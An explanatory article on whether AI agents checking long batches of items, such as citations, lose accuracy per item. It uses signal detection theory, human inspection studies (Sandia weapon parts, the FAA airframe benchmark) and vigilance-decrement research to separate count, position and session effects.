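# Does accuracy per item fall when AI agents check long batches of work?

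## What it means for accuracy per item to fall

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. An AI agent is a large language model running in a loop with tools, so it can search a database or open a file and use the results to continue. People increasingly ask agents to check lists of items and give a verdict on each one. The items might be claims in a report, abstracts in a literature search, student answers, code changes or another agent's steps.

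Human inspectors checked long batches of items in factories long before computers did, and researchers have studied them since the early 20th century. People catch fewer rare faults the longer they inspect without a break. Something similar may happen to AI models, which raises two separate questions. If an agent checks 200 items in a row, does it check the last as well as the first? Would it have checked each of them better in a batch of 20? One common way of scoring long batches doesn't answer either question.

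Suppose an agent checks the 200 citations at the end of a long review article and marks each one as sound or defective, and that 10 of them are defective, a prevalence of 5%. A defective citation may point to a paper that does not exist, or put the wrong authors on a real one. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a benchmark for automatic citation checkers, reports that the company GPTZero audited the 4,841 papers accepted at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025 and found 53 with fabricated references that peer reviewers had let through. Another conference, ICLR, ran an automated reference checker on its 2026 submissions.

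### Three ways to lay out the work

The person running the check can send 200 separate requests, each with the instructions and a single citation. They can also put all 200 citations into one prompt and ask for 200 verdicts. Or they can run one long agent session, in which the agent looks up a citation, records a verdict and goes on to the next.

These layouts differ in how much text the model has available when it gives a verdict. That text must fit in the context window, which holds everything a model can draw on while it writes a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page for developers who use the company's Claude models, compares the window to working memory and gives its size as 1 million tokens for the newer models. Instructions, earlier messages, tool results and the model's own earlier output all take up room. The page also says that accuracy and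 recall degrade as the token count grows, which it calls "context rot".

Two hundred citations of 100 tokens each total 20,000 tokens, so a single prompt containing them all takes up only a fiftieth of a million-token window. A session grows much faster. If the agent makes two lookups per citation and each returns 2,000 tokens, the results alone total 800,000 tokens by the end. Software can also compact a long session by replacing its earlier parts with a summary. The agent would then see only a summary of the first hundred or so citations when it checks citation 190.

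With separate calls, nothing carries over from one check to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the interface is stateless by default, so a program that wants to continue a conversation has to resend the whole history with every request. (A beta feature can store the conversation between requests.) If a program sends only the instructions and citation 173, the model receives no text from the other 199 citations, no earlier verdicts and no sign that 172 calls came before. The input would be identical if that citation came first, and the earlier calls do not change the model's weights. The agent may still be bad at checking citations, but the length of the list cannot make it less accurate.

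Verdicts from separate calls can still vary for other reasons. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical essay from an AI company, traces most of the variation between identical requests to server load. The number of requests a server processes together affects the order in which it adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. No information passes between the requests, so this noise should not grow along the list. A hosted model can also change over weeks. Kim and colleagues, who made one call per citation, measured a false alarm rate of 7.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 in May 2026 and 15.4% in September. Anyone who spread a batch over those months could mistake the change for a decline along the list. The obscure references may also be at the end of the list, which is a good reason to shuffle it first.

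When a model grades many items in a single prompt, its verdicts are no longer independent. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, give the example of a prompt with 25 items. By the time the model writes its verdict on the twelfth, it has processed the other 24 items and its own eleven earlier verdicts. They call a grader *separable* if each item would get the same verdict regardless of its position or the other items in the prompt, and they note that nothing in the design of these models guarantees this. Grading each item in a separate call does guarantee it, apart from numerical noise.

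### Count, position and session

A count effect is a change in average per-item accuracy as the number of items in the batch rises. To look for one, an experimenter can have an agent check the same citations in random batches of 1, 10, 50 and 200, then compare the share of right verdicts. If each batch size used different citations, one might get easier ones. A bigger batch is also a longer text, and the length could itself affect accuracy. To address this, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, tested two versions of their prompts. The first contained between 2 and 2,000 items, all of which every model in the comparison had got right one at a time. The second added irrelevant sentences to each item, which more than doubled the text without changing the number of items.

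A position effect is a difference in accuracy between early and late items of the same batch. The test is to check the same batch in different orders, so that each citation gets a verdict near the top, in the middle and near the end. Accuracy may be lowest in the middle, so a position effect is not always a decline. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, used this design with seven orders of the same items, but they asked for only one answer about the whole set. Such an answer can show that order matters, but not which items the model misjudged. Shuffling also gives every citation new immediate neighbours, so Xie and Alanwar ran separate conditions that change an item's slot, the order of its neighbours, and which items those neighbours are.

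Average accuracy can be lower in larger batches simply because later items are checked less accurately. Suppose the first 50 verdicts in any batch are 99% accurate and all later ones are 95% accurate. A batch of 50 then averages 99% and a batch of 200 averages 96%, even though batch size doesn't affect accuracy at any given position. Comparing the same position across batch sizes, such as the tenth citation of 50 and the tenth of 200, separates the effect of position from that of batch size. If accuracy is the same, the larger batch averages lower only because it has more late positions. If accuracy is lower for the tenth of 200, batch size itself reduces accuracy. That can happen when all the citations are in a single prompt, because the model has processed all 200 before it writes its first verdict.

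If a session feeds in citations one by one and the instructions don't give the total, the number of citations still to come cannot affect the agent's accuracy. At the tenth citation, the agent sees the same text whether none or 190 will follow. Any harm from a long session must come from the text accumulated so far, which includes earlier citations, search results, the agent's own verdicts, and perhaps a summary that replaces them. The session effect is the change in accuracy as this record grows.

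An experimenter can measure this by having the agent check the same citation in a fresh context (a new call containing only the instructions and the citation) and again after 50, 100 and 150 other checks. A gap would show that the session affects accuracy, but not which part of the record is responsible. With a model, unlike a person, the experimenter can edit that record and run the next step again, because developers can write the model's earlier turns themselves, as Anthropic notes in its documentation.

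*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes, using a simple task in which the model looks up numbers and keeps a running sum. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. They scored each step by whether the update was right given the previous total, so an early mistake did not make every later step count as wrong. If accuracy is lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when every earlier answer is right, then length alone lowers accuracy. If accuracy at turn 100 drops further as the share of planted errors rises, then earlier mistakes cause new ones. The same experiment on the citation agent would keep the first 150 checks in the record, correct any wrong verdicts among them, and test whether the agent becomes more accurate on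 citation 151.

This separation isn't possible for a human inspector, who reaches the 180th part late in the shift, after checking 179 others. Nobody can erase the inspector's memory of those parts.

### Per-item accuracy and whole-batch success

Many experiments with long batches report how often the whole batch comes out right instead of the share of verdicts that are right. That number falls as batches grow, even if accuracy per item stays the same. If each verdict is right with probability p, regardless of its position and the other verdicts, a batch of n items is free of errors with probability pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per item, this gives 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 for 100 citations and 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13 for 200. The agent is as accurate on the 200th citation as on the first, but a list of 200 contains two errors on average, and any error makes the whole batch count as wrong.

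Sinha and colleagues rearrange the formula to find the batch length at which the chance of getting every item right falls to a given level s. That length is ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the accuracy per item. The chance of a perfect batch falls to one half at 69 items if accuracy per item is 99%, and at 693 items if it is 99.9%. A difference of 0.9 percentage points, which most studies could barely detect, therefore changes the length at which an agent appears to start failing by a factor of ten.

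A steep drop in whole-batch success is therefore weak evidence that accuracy per item fell. In the padding experiment, every model's success rate was below 20% at 2,000 items, but a constant per-item accuracy of 99.92% would be enough to give 20%. Finding out whether accuracy was constant requires looking at the individual verdicts.

Scores for a whole batch can also overstate accuracy per item. In the experiment with seven orders, the model had to name the more frequent of two labels among 2,000 items split 1,100 to 900. Chen and colleagues calculate that a model with only 90% accuracy per item would give the wrong answer about once in a billion attempts if its errors were independent. Such a model could get a perfect score while mislabeling 200 items.

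Some benchmarks use both kinds of scoring. *LongProc* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a test of long structured outputs, scores the extraction of data from web pages row by row. For other tasks, such as tracing a route through a list of cities, it requires the entire output to match the right answer. When scores drop as outputs get longer, the row-by-row score gives some evidence about accuracy per item, but the exact-match score would drop even if accuracy per item stayed the same.

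The constant-error formula is still a useful baseline. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) uses it to assess agents on tasks of increasing length. One model, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so a constant error rate predicts success on 0.758⁴ ≈ 33% of tasks about four times as long. It succeeded on 22.2%. The paper suggests that this shortfall occurs because agents stick with a mistake once they have made it. Longer tasks may also contain harder steps, which this comparison cannot rule out.

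The formula also assumes that verdicts are independent, which is doubtful when they share a context. Suppose every verdict is wrong in one batch out of a hundred and every verdict in the other batches is right. Per-item accuracy is still 99%, but whole-batch success is also 99%, rather than the 13% the formula predicts for batches of 200.

### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

The share of right verdicts combines two kinds of error that an editor would want to measure separately. The agent can pass a defective citation, which is a miss, or flag a sound one, which is a false alarm. Its hit rate is the share of defective citations that it catches, and its miss rate is the share that it passes. Its false alarm rate is the share of sound citations that it flags. Research on human inspectors distinguishes the same two errors. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury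 and colleagues, notes that in manufacturing a miss can let a bad part leave the factory, while a false alarm raises costs and waste. It names signal detection theory as one of the two theories that inspection research uses most.

The theory starts from the idea that each citation yields some amount of evidence that it is defective. The amount varies, and it tends to be higher for defective citations, but the two ranges overlap. The checker flags whatever exceeds a threshold. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two ranges in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to decisions by language models about when to act, gives the standard formulas:

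d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate and F is the false alarm rate. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the centre of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A positive c means the checker is biased against flagging items.

Suppose the citation agent catches 80% of the defective citations early in its work and flags 5% of the sound ones. Later it catches 67% and flags 2%. The agent still separates good citations from bad equally well, although its miss rate has risen from a fifth to a third. z(0.80) − z(0.05) is 0.84 + 1.64, and z(0.67) − z(0.02) is 0.44 + 2.05, and both come to 2.49 when computed from unrounded values. The miss rate rose only because the agent's criterion moved from 0.40 to 0.81, which means it now requires more evidence before it flags a citation.

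Misses can rise by the same amount if the threshold stays where it was but the agent starts to skip one citation in six and passes whatever it skips. The hit rate again falls to 67%, but the false alarm rate drops only to 4.2%, and d′ falls to 2.16. The table gives the expected results for the list of 200 if each pattern held throughout.

| | Early pattern | Stricter criterion | Skips one in six |
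|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 67% | 67% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 2% | 4.2% |
| d′ | 2.49 | 2.49 | 2.16 |
| Criterion c | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Defective citations passed (of 10) | 2.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Sound citations flagged (of 190) | 9.5 | 3.8 | 7.9 |
| Overall accuracy | 94.3% | 96.5% | 94.4% |

In both cases the agent misses a third of the defective citations, but overall accuracy doesn't show this. With the stricter criterion, overall accuracy rises by about two points, because sound citations outnumber defective ones 19 to 1 and the agent now wrongly flags far fewer of them. With the skipping, it hardly changes. The two problems also need different fixes. A new instruction about when to flag might undo the shift in criterion, but no change of threshold will fix the skipping, because the agent never collected the evidence.

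Hit rates alone are misleading in the same way. In Kim and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both caught about 91% of the fabricated or corrupted citations, but DeepSeek also flagged 70% of the sound ones, compared with 16% for Sonnet. The formula above gives a d′ of about 0.8 for DeepSeek and 2.4 for Sonnet.

Some evidence suggests that a model's criterion moves easily. In the same study, changing the wording of the prompt shifted a model's false alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) counts refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. It found that system prompts affect how readily a model refuses more than how well it distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones. Neither study concerns long batches, but they suggest checking the false alarms before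 attributing a rise in misses along a batch to lost ability.

The formulas assume that the evidence is equally spread out for sound and defective items. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) found that this was false for all three models in a study of 168,000 trials. The slope used to measure the difference would be 1 if the spreads were equal, but it ranged from 0.52 to 0.84. With a slope of 0.6, an agent that starts at 80% hits and 5% false alarms and tightens its criterion until false alarms reach 2% would still catch about 72% of the defects. The standard formula would then put d′ at 2.65, which would look like better discrimination even though the agent had only become more cautious. Researchers can avoid this error by collecting a confidence rating with each verdict, which lets them plot hits against false alarms at many thresholds.

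The more common problem is small samples. An agent will sometimes catch all ten defects in a batch, which gives a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the totals, but ten defects are still too few to estimate the hit rate precisely. At a true hit rate of 80%, the standard error on ten defects is about 13 percentage points, as large as the drop from 80% to 67% in the example. To have the customary 80% chance of detecting that drop, an experiment needs nearly 180 defective citations in each condition, or about 18 lists of 200 at 5% prevalence.

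## How many defects human inspectors miss

Miss rates of 30% are ordinary in human inspection, so measuring a decline in accuracy requires knowing the initial miss rate. An inspector who misses 30% of the defects in the last hour of a shift may seem fatigued, but may have missed 30% in the first hour too.

Most inspection tasks have an error rate of 20% to 30%, according to See and colleagues, who cite a 1975 work by Drury and Fox. The lowest rate See and colleagues cite, one error in a thousand, applies mainly to very simple accept-or-reject tasks. Studies by Joseph Juran, an influential writer on quality control, put the effectiveness of inspecting every item at about 87%, according to a blog post, Lean Journey's *100% Final Inspection is Not 100% Accurate*. Neither the 20% to 30% range nor the 87% figure separates misses from false alarms, so neither is a miss rate.

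Judi See, a human-factors researcher at the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, reviewed inspection research going back to the 1950s in *Visual inspection* (2012). See's later slides, *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (2014), list the main findings. Misses are more common than false alarms, inspectors differ greatly from one another, and how well they detect defects changes over time.

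### See's experiment on weapon parts

In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, See measured both kinds of error in 82 people who inspect parts for nuclear weapons. They checked 140 small foil tabs for eight kinds of defect, including tears, creases and fingerprints. The plan called for people who had inspected parts routinely for at least a year, and for training them to 90% accuracy before the test. For each tab, the inspectors decided whether it was defective, rated their confidence and named any defects they saw, which took about a minute.

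The inspectors caught 85% of the defective tabs but also rejected 35% of the good ones. In a hypothetical batch of 100 tabs with 20 defective, they would catch 17 defects and scrap 28 good tabs. See compares the 85% hit rate with an industry average of 80% and concludes that the inspectors were not vastly better than average, and that their hit rate came with an unusually high scrap rate.

The average also combines very different defect types, with accuracy in See's preliminary results ranging from about 10% for some to about 90% for others. If the hard types come late in a batch, accuracy could seem to fall because of the batch's length when the later items are just harder, and the same could happen with obscure citations.

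See tested a partial second check as well, in which another inspector re-examined only the tabs that the first had judged with low or medium confidence. The finished study found that this was neither effective nor efficient, although her earlier slides, written while data were still coming in, had suggested that it might improve accuracy.

A likely reason is that confidence ratings cannot identify a defect that the first inspector never noticed. Suppose the first inspector flags 85 of 100 defective tabs and passes 15, but is unsure about only 5 of the 15 misses and 20 of the 85 correct flags. A second inspector with the same 85% hit rate rechecks those 25 doubtful tabs, and the second verdict replaces the first. The second inspector will catch about 4 of the 5 doubtful misses but wrongly pass 3 of the 20 doubtful flags, so the overall hit rate rises from 85% to about 86%. In practice the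 gain could be even smaller, because doubtful tabs are probably harder than average for the second inspector too.

### The airframe benchmark

Aircraft inspectors show a different balance of misses and false alarms. The FAA's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996) describes an experiment that the FAA, the US aviation regulator, ran with Sandia National Laboratories. Twelve working inspectors from four airlines each spent two days examining a retired Boeing 737 and a set of test panels. In two of the tasks, the researchers knew which items were cracked, so they could count false alarms as well as misses.

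In the first task, eleven inspectors checked 98 metal tie-clips inside the top of the fuselage, 24 of which were cracked. Each found between 12 and 21 of the cracked clips. In the second, all twelve inspected 38.5 feet of riveted joint on the test panels, with 117 cracks long enough to show beyond the rivet heads. Each found between 22 and 77. The table shows discrimination and criterion for each task, calculated with the standard formulas from the inspectors' pooled results. The panel values are approximate because the hit rate is based on cracks and the false alarm rate on rivet sites.

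| Task | Hit rate | Miss rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foil tabs (See) | 85% | 15% | 35% | 1.4 | −0.33 |
| Tie-clips (FAA) | 70% | 30% | 4% | 2.3 | 0.61 |
| Riveted panels (FAA) | 46% | 54% | 3% | 1.7 | 0.97 |

See's inspectors had the lowest miss rate and also the lowest d′. They caught so many defects partly because they were ready to reject almost anything suspicious. The tasks differ too much to rank the groups of inspectors against each other.

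Many of the cracks in the experiment were smaller than airlines count on detecting when they schedule inspections. The FAA suggests that for many of them, it makes more sense to ask how a few inspectors found them than why the others missed them. Inspectors also often flagged a spot to request an eddy-current test, which detects cracks electrically, so a false alarm would not necessarily lead to a needless repair.

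The inspectors missed large flaws too. The researchers classed 13 flaws on the aircraft as easy to detect, and the inspectors reported them in 111 of 155 opportunities, or 72%. All twelve inspectors reported a frame that had broken in two, but only three reported a clearly visible crack about five inches above the break. At least one deliberately stopped looking there, reasoning that mechanics would have to repair the entire frame anyway. The same reasoning might explain why only four reported another crack at the bottom of that frame. Without those two cracks, the hit rate is 79%, close to See's industry average.

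Fatigue does not explain the worst results well. The panels took 48 minutes on average, and each inspector did the tasks in a different random order, so the panels did not always come at the end of a tiring second day. However, these rates are averages over whole tasks, so they include any decline within a task.

The same inspectors did not do badly on every task. The inspector who found only 22 of the 117 cracks on the panels found 19 of the 24 cracked tie-clips, with one false alarm, and missed just one of the 13 obvious flaws. The FAA's explanation is that the cracks on the panels probably did not look the way this inspector expected.

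### Search, then decision

An inspector can miss a crack by never seeing it, or by seeing it and deciding it is only a scratch. The FAA used videotapes of the panel task to distinguish these two errors. If the inspector paused at a rivet and moved the flashlight or their head for another view, the researchers counted the search as successful and the inspector's verdict as a decision. If the inspector moved straight past a cracked rivet, they counted a search failure.

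Search was the weaker step for most of the eleven inspectors whose tapes were usable. They located 44% to 69% of the visible indications. One located 53%, judged all of those correctly and raised no false alarms, so all of that inspector's misses came from search. The inspector with the unexpected-looking cracks located 49% and recognised only 44% of those as cracks. Multiplying the two gives a hit rate of about 22%, close to the 20% that the FAA measured on the taped rivets.

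Colin Drury, a human-factors researcher at the University at Buffalo, had proposed this two-step model in *Inspection of Sheet Materials* (1975). He ran one experiment on how well inspectors located known defects in sheets of glass, and another on how well they judged whether a small dot was above or below the permitted standard. He used the results to predict how inspectors would perform in the factory. See and colleagues report that across 11 data sets, including airport baggage screening, the model's predictions correlated with observed hits and false alarms at above 0.8 in all but one case.

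In the model, the chance of a hit is the chance that the search finds the flaw multiplied by the chance that the inspector then flags it. Time limits the first of these. The eye takes in a small area during each brief pause, or fixation, and then jumps elsewhere. If fixations land at random and each has a small chance q of catching the flaw, the chance that n fixations all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nq). Written in terms of time, this becomes:

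P(found within time t) = 1 − e^(−t/τ)

Here τ, the average time to find the flaw, is the length of a fixation divided by q. A small flaw or a large surface makes q smaller and τ longer.

Suppose an inspector makes three fixations a second and each has a 1 in 15 chance of catching the flaw, so τ is 5 seconds. Suppose also that the inspector flags 95% of the flaws found in the search. The table shows what happens when this inspector has 30 minutes to check different numbers of parts.

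| Parts in 30 minutes | Seconds per part | Flaws found by search | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 20 | 98% | 93% |
| 120 | 15 | 95% | 90% |
| 180 | 10 | 86% | 82% |
| 360 | 5 | 63% | 60% |

At 360 parts, the inspector misses 40% of the defects from the first minute because there isn't time to look at everything. The inspector is not tired and judges each mark as well as ever. Slowing down has diminishing returns. Going from 5 to 10 seconds per part catches 22 more defects per hundred, while going from 15 to 20 seconds catches only 3 more.

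More time can also produce more false alarms, because the inspector finds more harmless marks to misjudge. If every sound part has one harmless mark that is as easy to find as a real flaw, and the inspector mistakes 5% of the marks found for defects, the false alarm rate rises from 3.2% at 5 seconds to 4.9% at 20. See and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which too little time leads to misses and too much leads to false alarms. In this example, though, the hit rate rises far more than the false alarm rate, and d′ increases from 2.1 to 3.1.

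A systematic search finds flaws much faster than a random one. If each fixation covers a fifteenth of the surface and none overlap, the same inspector can cover the whole surface in 5 seconds, while a random search would find only 63% of the flaws in that time. *Extension of the visual search models of inspection* derives the curves for systematic searches with and without overlap. Real inspectors fall somewhere between random and systematic search. The FAA's observers saw some inspectors follow a fixed pattern, then lose their place after stopping to mark and describe an obvious flaw.

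The model predicts what happens when the same person has less time, and testing that requires an experimenter to set the pace. The FAA's evidence and a study by a researcher named Thackray instead compare people who chose their own pace. The FAA's inspectors who spent longer on the panels were not reliably better at finding the cracks. Thackray's study of simulated inspections, reported in Flight Safety Foundation (1996), found no relationship between speed and accuracy. But someone who finds flaws quickly can finish early, which would hide any accuracy lost by rushing. One FAA result is consistent with the model: inspectors who were slower across all the tasks found more of the cracked tie-clips (a rank correlation of 0.77). The top-ranked inspectors had also inspected this type of aircraft most recently, so experience may account for part of the correlation.

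A factory therefore has to decide how long to inspect each part. *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* uses the random-search model to find the speed that balances the cost of time against the cost of errors, both for inspectors who set their own pace and for those whose pace is set for them. *Limits to human optimization in inspection performance* tested ten people on a task with both a search and a decision, and found that they only partly followed the best strategy. They adjusted their decision criterion to the probabilities and costs, and stopped searching after completing whole scans, as the strategy required. But they often used simpler decision rules when the task combined both steps.

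### What lot size adds

In the 30-minute example, an inspector catches 93% of the defects in a batch of 90 parts and 60% in a batch of 360. The entire difference comes from having less time per part, though a comparison of the two batches would show it as a large effect of batch size.

Allowing 10 seconds per part in both lots fixes this problem, but the smaller lot then takes 15 minutes and the larger one an hour. Any difference in detection could come from the longer time on task, which can itself reduce detection. Researchers cannot change the number of parts an inspector checks while keeping both the time per part and the total time the same.

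An experimenter could instead change how the work is divided. One group would inspect 360 parts as a single lot, and another would inspect the same parts, in the same order and at the same pace, as four lots of 90 without extra breaks. A difference between the groups would come from the division itself, perhaps because people work differently when they expect 350 more parts than when they expect 80. None of the inspection studies described above made this comparison. See and colleagues list 40 factors that affect inspection, including pacing, defect rate and shift duration, but not lot size. These studies therefore don't directly support the idea that a large lot makes people less accurate when pace and time on task stay the same.

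The nearest evidence is about how much a person has to search at once. In its summary of earlier laboratory work, the FAA notes that detection falls when people must search a larger area in a fixed time. People also take longer to search a display with more objects, even though they get through more objects per second.

An AI agent can face the same constraint if it has a fixed number of lookups for the whole list. With 400 lookups, it can make 20 for each of 20 citations, but only two for each of 200. Accuracy per citation could then fall because the agent gathers less evidence, even if the longer context does not itself reduce accuracy. A fair test of batch size would keep the number of lookups per citation constant.

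Code review, in which one programmer checks another's changes, raises the same problem. A reviewer who spends half an hour on every change reads a 1,000-line change ten times as fast as a 100-line one. If the reviewer finds fewer defects per line in the larger change, speed alone could explain it. Larger changes might also contain fewer defects per line. Nobody knows how many defects each change contained, so the number found per line doesn't show what share the reviewer caught. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to plant known defects in changes of different sizes and control how long reviewers spent on each line.

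### Why factories inspect only part of a lot

Instead of inspecting every part quickly, an inspector can use acceptance sampling, which means checking a random sample and using the result to accept or reject the whole lot. The sample can be small because, when the lot is much larger than the sample, precision depends mainly on the number of parts sampled and hardly at all on the size of the lot.

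Suppose a factory checks 60 parts from each lot of several thousand and rejects the lot if it finds any defects. If 5% of the parts are defective and the inspector makes no mistakes, the chance of accepting the lot is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. At a minute per part, checking the sample takes an hour, while checking 3,000 parts would take 50 hours.

Inspector error changes these odds. With the 70% hit rate from the tie-clip task and no false alarms, the inspector would flag 3.5% of the parts on average, and the chance of accepting the same bad lot would rise to 0.965⁶⁰, or about 12%. False alarms have an even larger effect. At that task's 4% false-alarm rate, the factory would accept a lot with no defects only 0.96⁶⁰ of the time, or about 9%, unless someone rechecked the flagged parts.

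Statisticians can redesign a sampling plan to allow for such errors, but they usually assume constant error rates. *Integrating human factors models into statistical quality control* argues that both kinds of error change with the quality of the incoming parts, their complexity and the type of fault. It proposes building the search and decision model into the plan, so that the expected error rates vary with inspection conditions.

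An editor could carefully check a sample of 60 citations to estimate whether a long bibliography is reliable, but this would not find the defective citations outside the sample.

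## How human inspection changes with time on task

An average miss rate for a whole task can hide a rise in misses as the task goes on. Psychologists call it the vigilance decrement when people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they spend on a task. A signal is whatever the person has to find, such as a crack or a blip on a radar screen. Research on this began in the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers missed more German submarines the longer they watched. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies chapter on monitoring by tank crews, notes that these observers were extensively trained and clearly wanted to do well.

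### Mackworth's clock

The Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth devised the Clock Test. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a six-inch pointer that moved around a blank white face one step every second. Participants had to report when it occasionally skipped a step. Shalev gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How one man beat the Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. At either rate, at most one movement in a hundred was a skip.

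In Mackworth's two-hour sessions, according to the National Academies chapter, detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour and then more slowly. Participants who took a half-hour break after their first 30 minutes recovered fully. Another group waited for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Waiting made their detection worse overall, but it rose sharply when the call came. A third group also watched a display of an aircraft that supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth warned them to be on high alert then and to expect more signals, but this had no effect.

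Later studies found that the decline is usually complete 20 to 35 minutes into the task, with at least half of it occurring in the first 15 minutes. In very demanding tasks, it can start within the first few minutes. Comparing the first hour of a shift with the last could therefore miss most of the decline.

### Which tasks lose discrimination

A falling hit rate can come from weaker discrimination, a stricter criterion for reporting a target, or both. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the disagreement over the cause to two papers from 1963. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that people's criterion became stricter as the watch went on. Jane Mackworth and a co-author found that discrimination (d′) fell when people watched a clock whose hand occasionally paused.

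Raja Parasuraman tried to reconcile such results in the late 1970s by sorting tasks into types. In a simultaneous task, everything needed for the judgment is present at once, as when an inspector checks whether two printed dates match. In a successive task, the person compares each item with a standard held in memory, as when an inspector judges whether a print is darker than usual. Parasuraman concluded that d′ falls over time only when a task is successive and items arrive quickly, about every 2.5 seconds or faster.

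In a 1979 experiment, Parasuraman played listeners sounds either 15 or 30 times a minute for 45 minutes. Some listeners had to detect a tone inside a burst of noise (a simultaneous task). Others heard a tone every time and had to notice when it was slightly louder than usual (a successive task). Hits and false alarms both fell in all four groups, which suggests that listeners in each group adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a signal. Sensitivity (d′) fell only in the group doing the successive task at the faster pace.

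In 1995 Judi See, who later ran the study of weapon parts, and three colleagues challenged this rule in a meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. They measured the drop in discrimination between the first and last periods, divided by a measure of the random variation in the scores. The average was 0.71, and most conditions showed some drop. The table gives the averages by type of task, as Klein and Feltmate reprint them. Its condition counts add up to 136, not 138. "Sensory" items differ in a physical property such as brightness, and "cognitive" items are symbols such as digits.

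| Type of task | Pace | Items | Conditions | Drop in discrimination (effect size) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Slow | Sensory | 7 | 0.91 |
| Simultaneous | Slow | Cognitive | 1 | 0.00 |
| Simultaneous | Fast | Sensory | 30 | 0.74 |
| Simultaneous | Fast | Cognitive | 30 | 0.47 |
| Successive | Slow | Sensory | 15 | 0.38 |
| Successive | Slow | Cognitive | 3 | 0.78 |
| Successive | Fast | Sensory | 45 | 0.72 |
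| Successive | Fast | Cognitive | 5 | 0.76 |

Parasuraman's rule predicts a drop only in the last two rows, but fast simultaneous tasks with sensory items show an equally large drop. Pace still matters for some tasks. In the meta-analysis's regression, the predicted drop rose from near zero at the slowest pace to about 1.0 at the fastest for successive sensory tasks, and from near zero to about 0.5 for simultaneous cognitive tasks. Comparing citations with database records is a simultaneous cognitive task, and a person does it far more slowly than the participants in these experiments did their tasks.

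These effect sizes do not directly show how many more defects an inspector will miss. An earlier review by John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, found that when studies reported a significant fall in d′, it was around 20%. Suppose an inspector starts with an 80% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate, as the citation agent did in the earlier example. If d′ falls by 20% and the criterion c stays the same, the hit rate drops to about 72% and the false alarm rate rises to about 8%. In vigilance experiments, false alarms usually fall with time, so weaker discrimination can't fully explain those results.

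### What might cause the decline

The most popular explanation is resource depletion, the theory that sustained watching is hard work and uses up mental resources faster than a person can replenish them. It predicts that discrimination will fall, that it will fall more on harder and faster tasks, and that rest will restore it. The full recovery after Mackworth's half-hour break fits the theory, but the sharp improvement after a phone call fits less well because the call provided no long rest.

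The rival underload theory holds that the task is so monotonous that people stop thinking about it and respond automatically. It predicts that performance will be normal except for occasional lapses, and that a more engaging task will help. Its supporters used a test in which people press a key for every digit except one, such as 3, and found that absent-minded people made more errors. In reply, *Vigilance is effortful not mindless* (Grier, 2003) cites an experiment with a traditional vigilance task. Absent-minded participants did as well as the others but rated the task as more demanding, which suggests that they compensated with extra effort.

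Making the task harder should help under the underload theory and hurt under the depletion theory, but the evidence is mixed. In one 1984 study, participants watched pairs of digits for a signal. Detection fell over time when the signal was a pair that differed by no more than 1, but gradually rose when the pair also had to add up to between 4 and 14. Later experiments did not reproduce the improvement. Other researchers had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, but in another experiment people who watched three displays got worse from the first signal.

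The resource-control theory, proposed by Thomson, Besner and Smilek in 2015, combines parts of both. In this theory, mental capacity stays the same, but attention tends to drift towards a person's own thoughts as the control that keeps it on the task weakens. Like depletion, the theory predicts a fall in discrimination because less attention goes to the task. But it allows a quick recovery if something brings the person's attention back, so it explains the phone call more easily.

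The fourth explanation is that people's expectations change. Participants often begin a session overestimating how common signals are, so they report too many. As they learn the true rate, they report fewer, and hits and false alarms both fall while discrimination stays the same. A. Craig analysed 30 published studies and found that the ratio of reports to actual signals often started above 1 and fell towards it, which supports this explanation. The theory also predicts that training matters. Several experiments have found that people trained with frequent signals later detect more signals than people trained with rare ones, whatever the rate in the test.

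Of these explanations, a shift in expectation is the most plausible for AI agents, because an agent's context can contain a long run of "sound" verdicts, which might make it less likely to flag the next item. A model has no obvious equivalent of a mental resource that runs down, because its weights do not change during a session. It also has no equivalent of arousal, which probably contributes to the decline in animals, since caffeine reduces a similar decline in jumping spiders and stimulants reverse one in rats.

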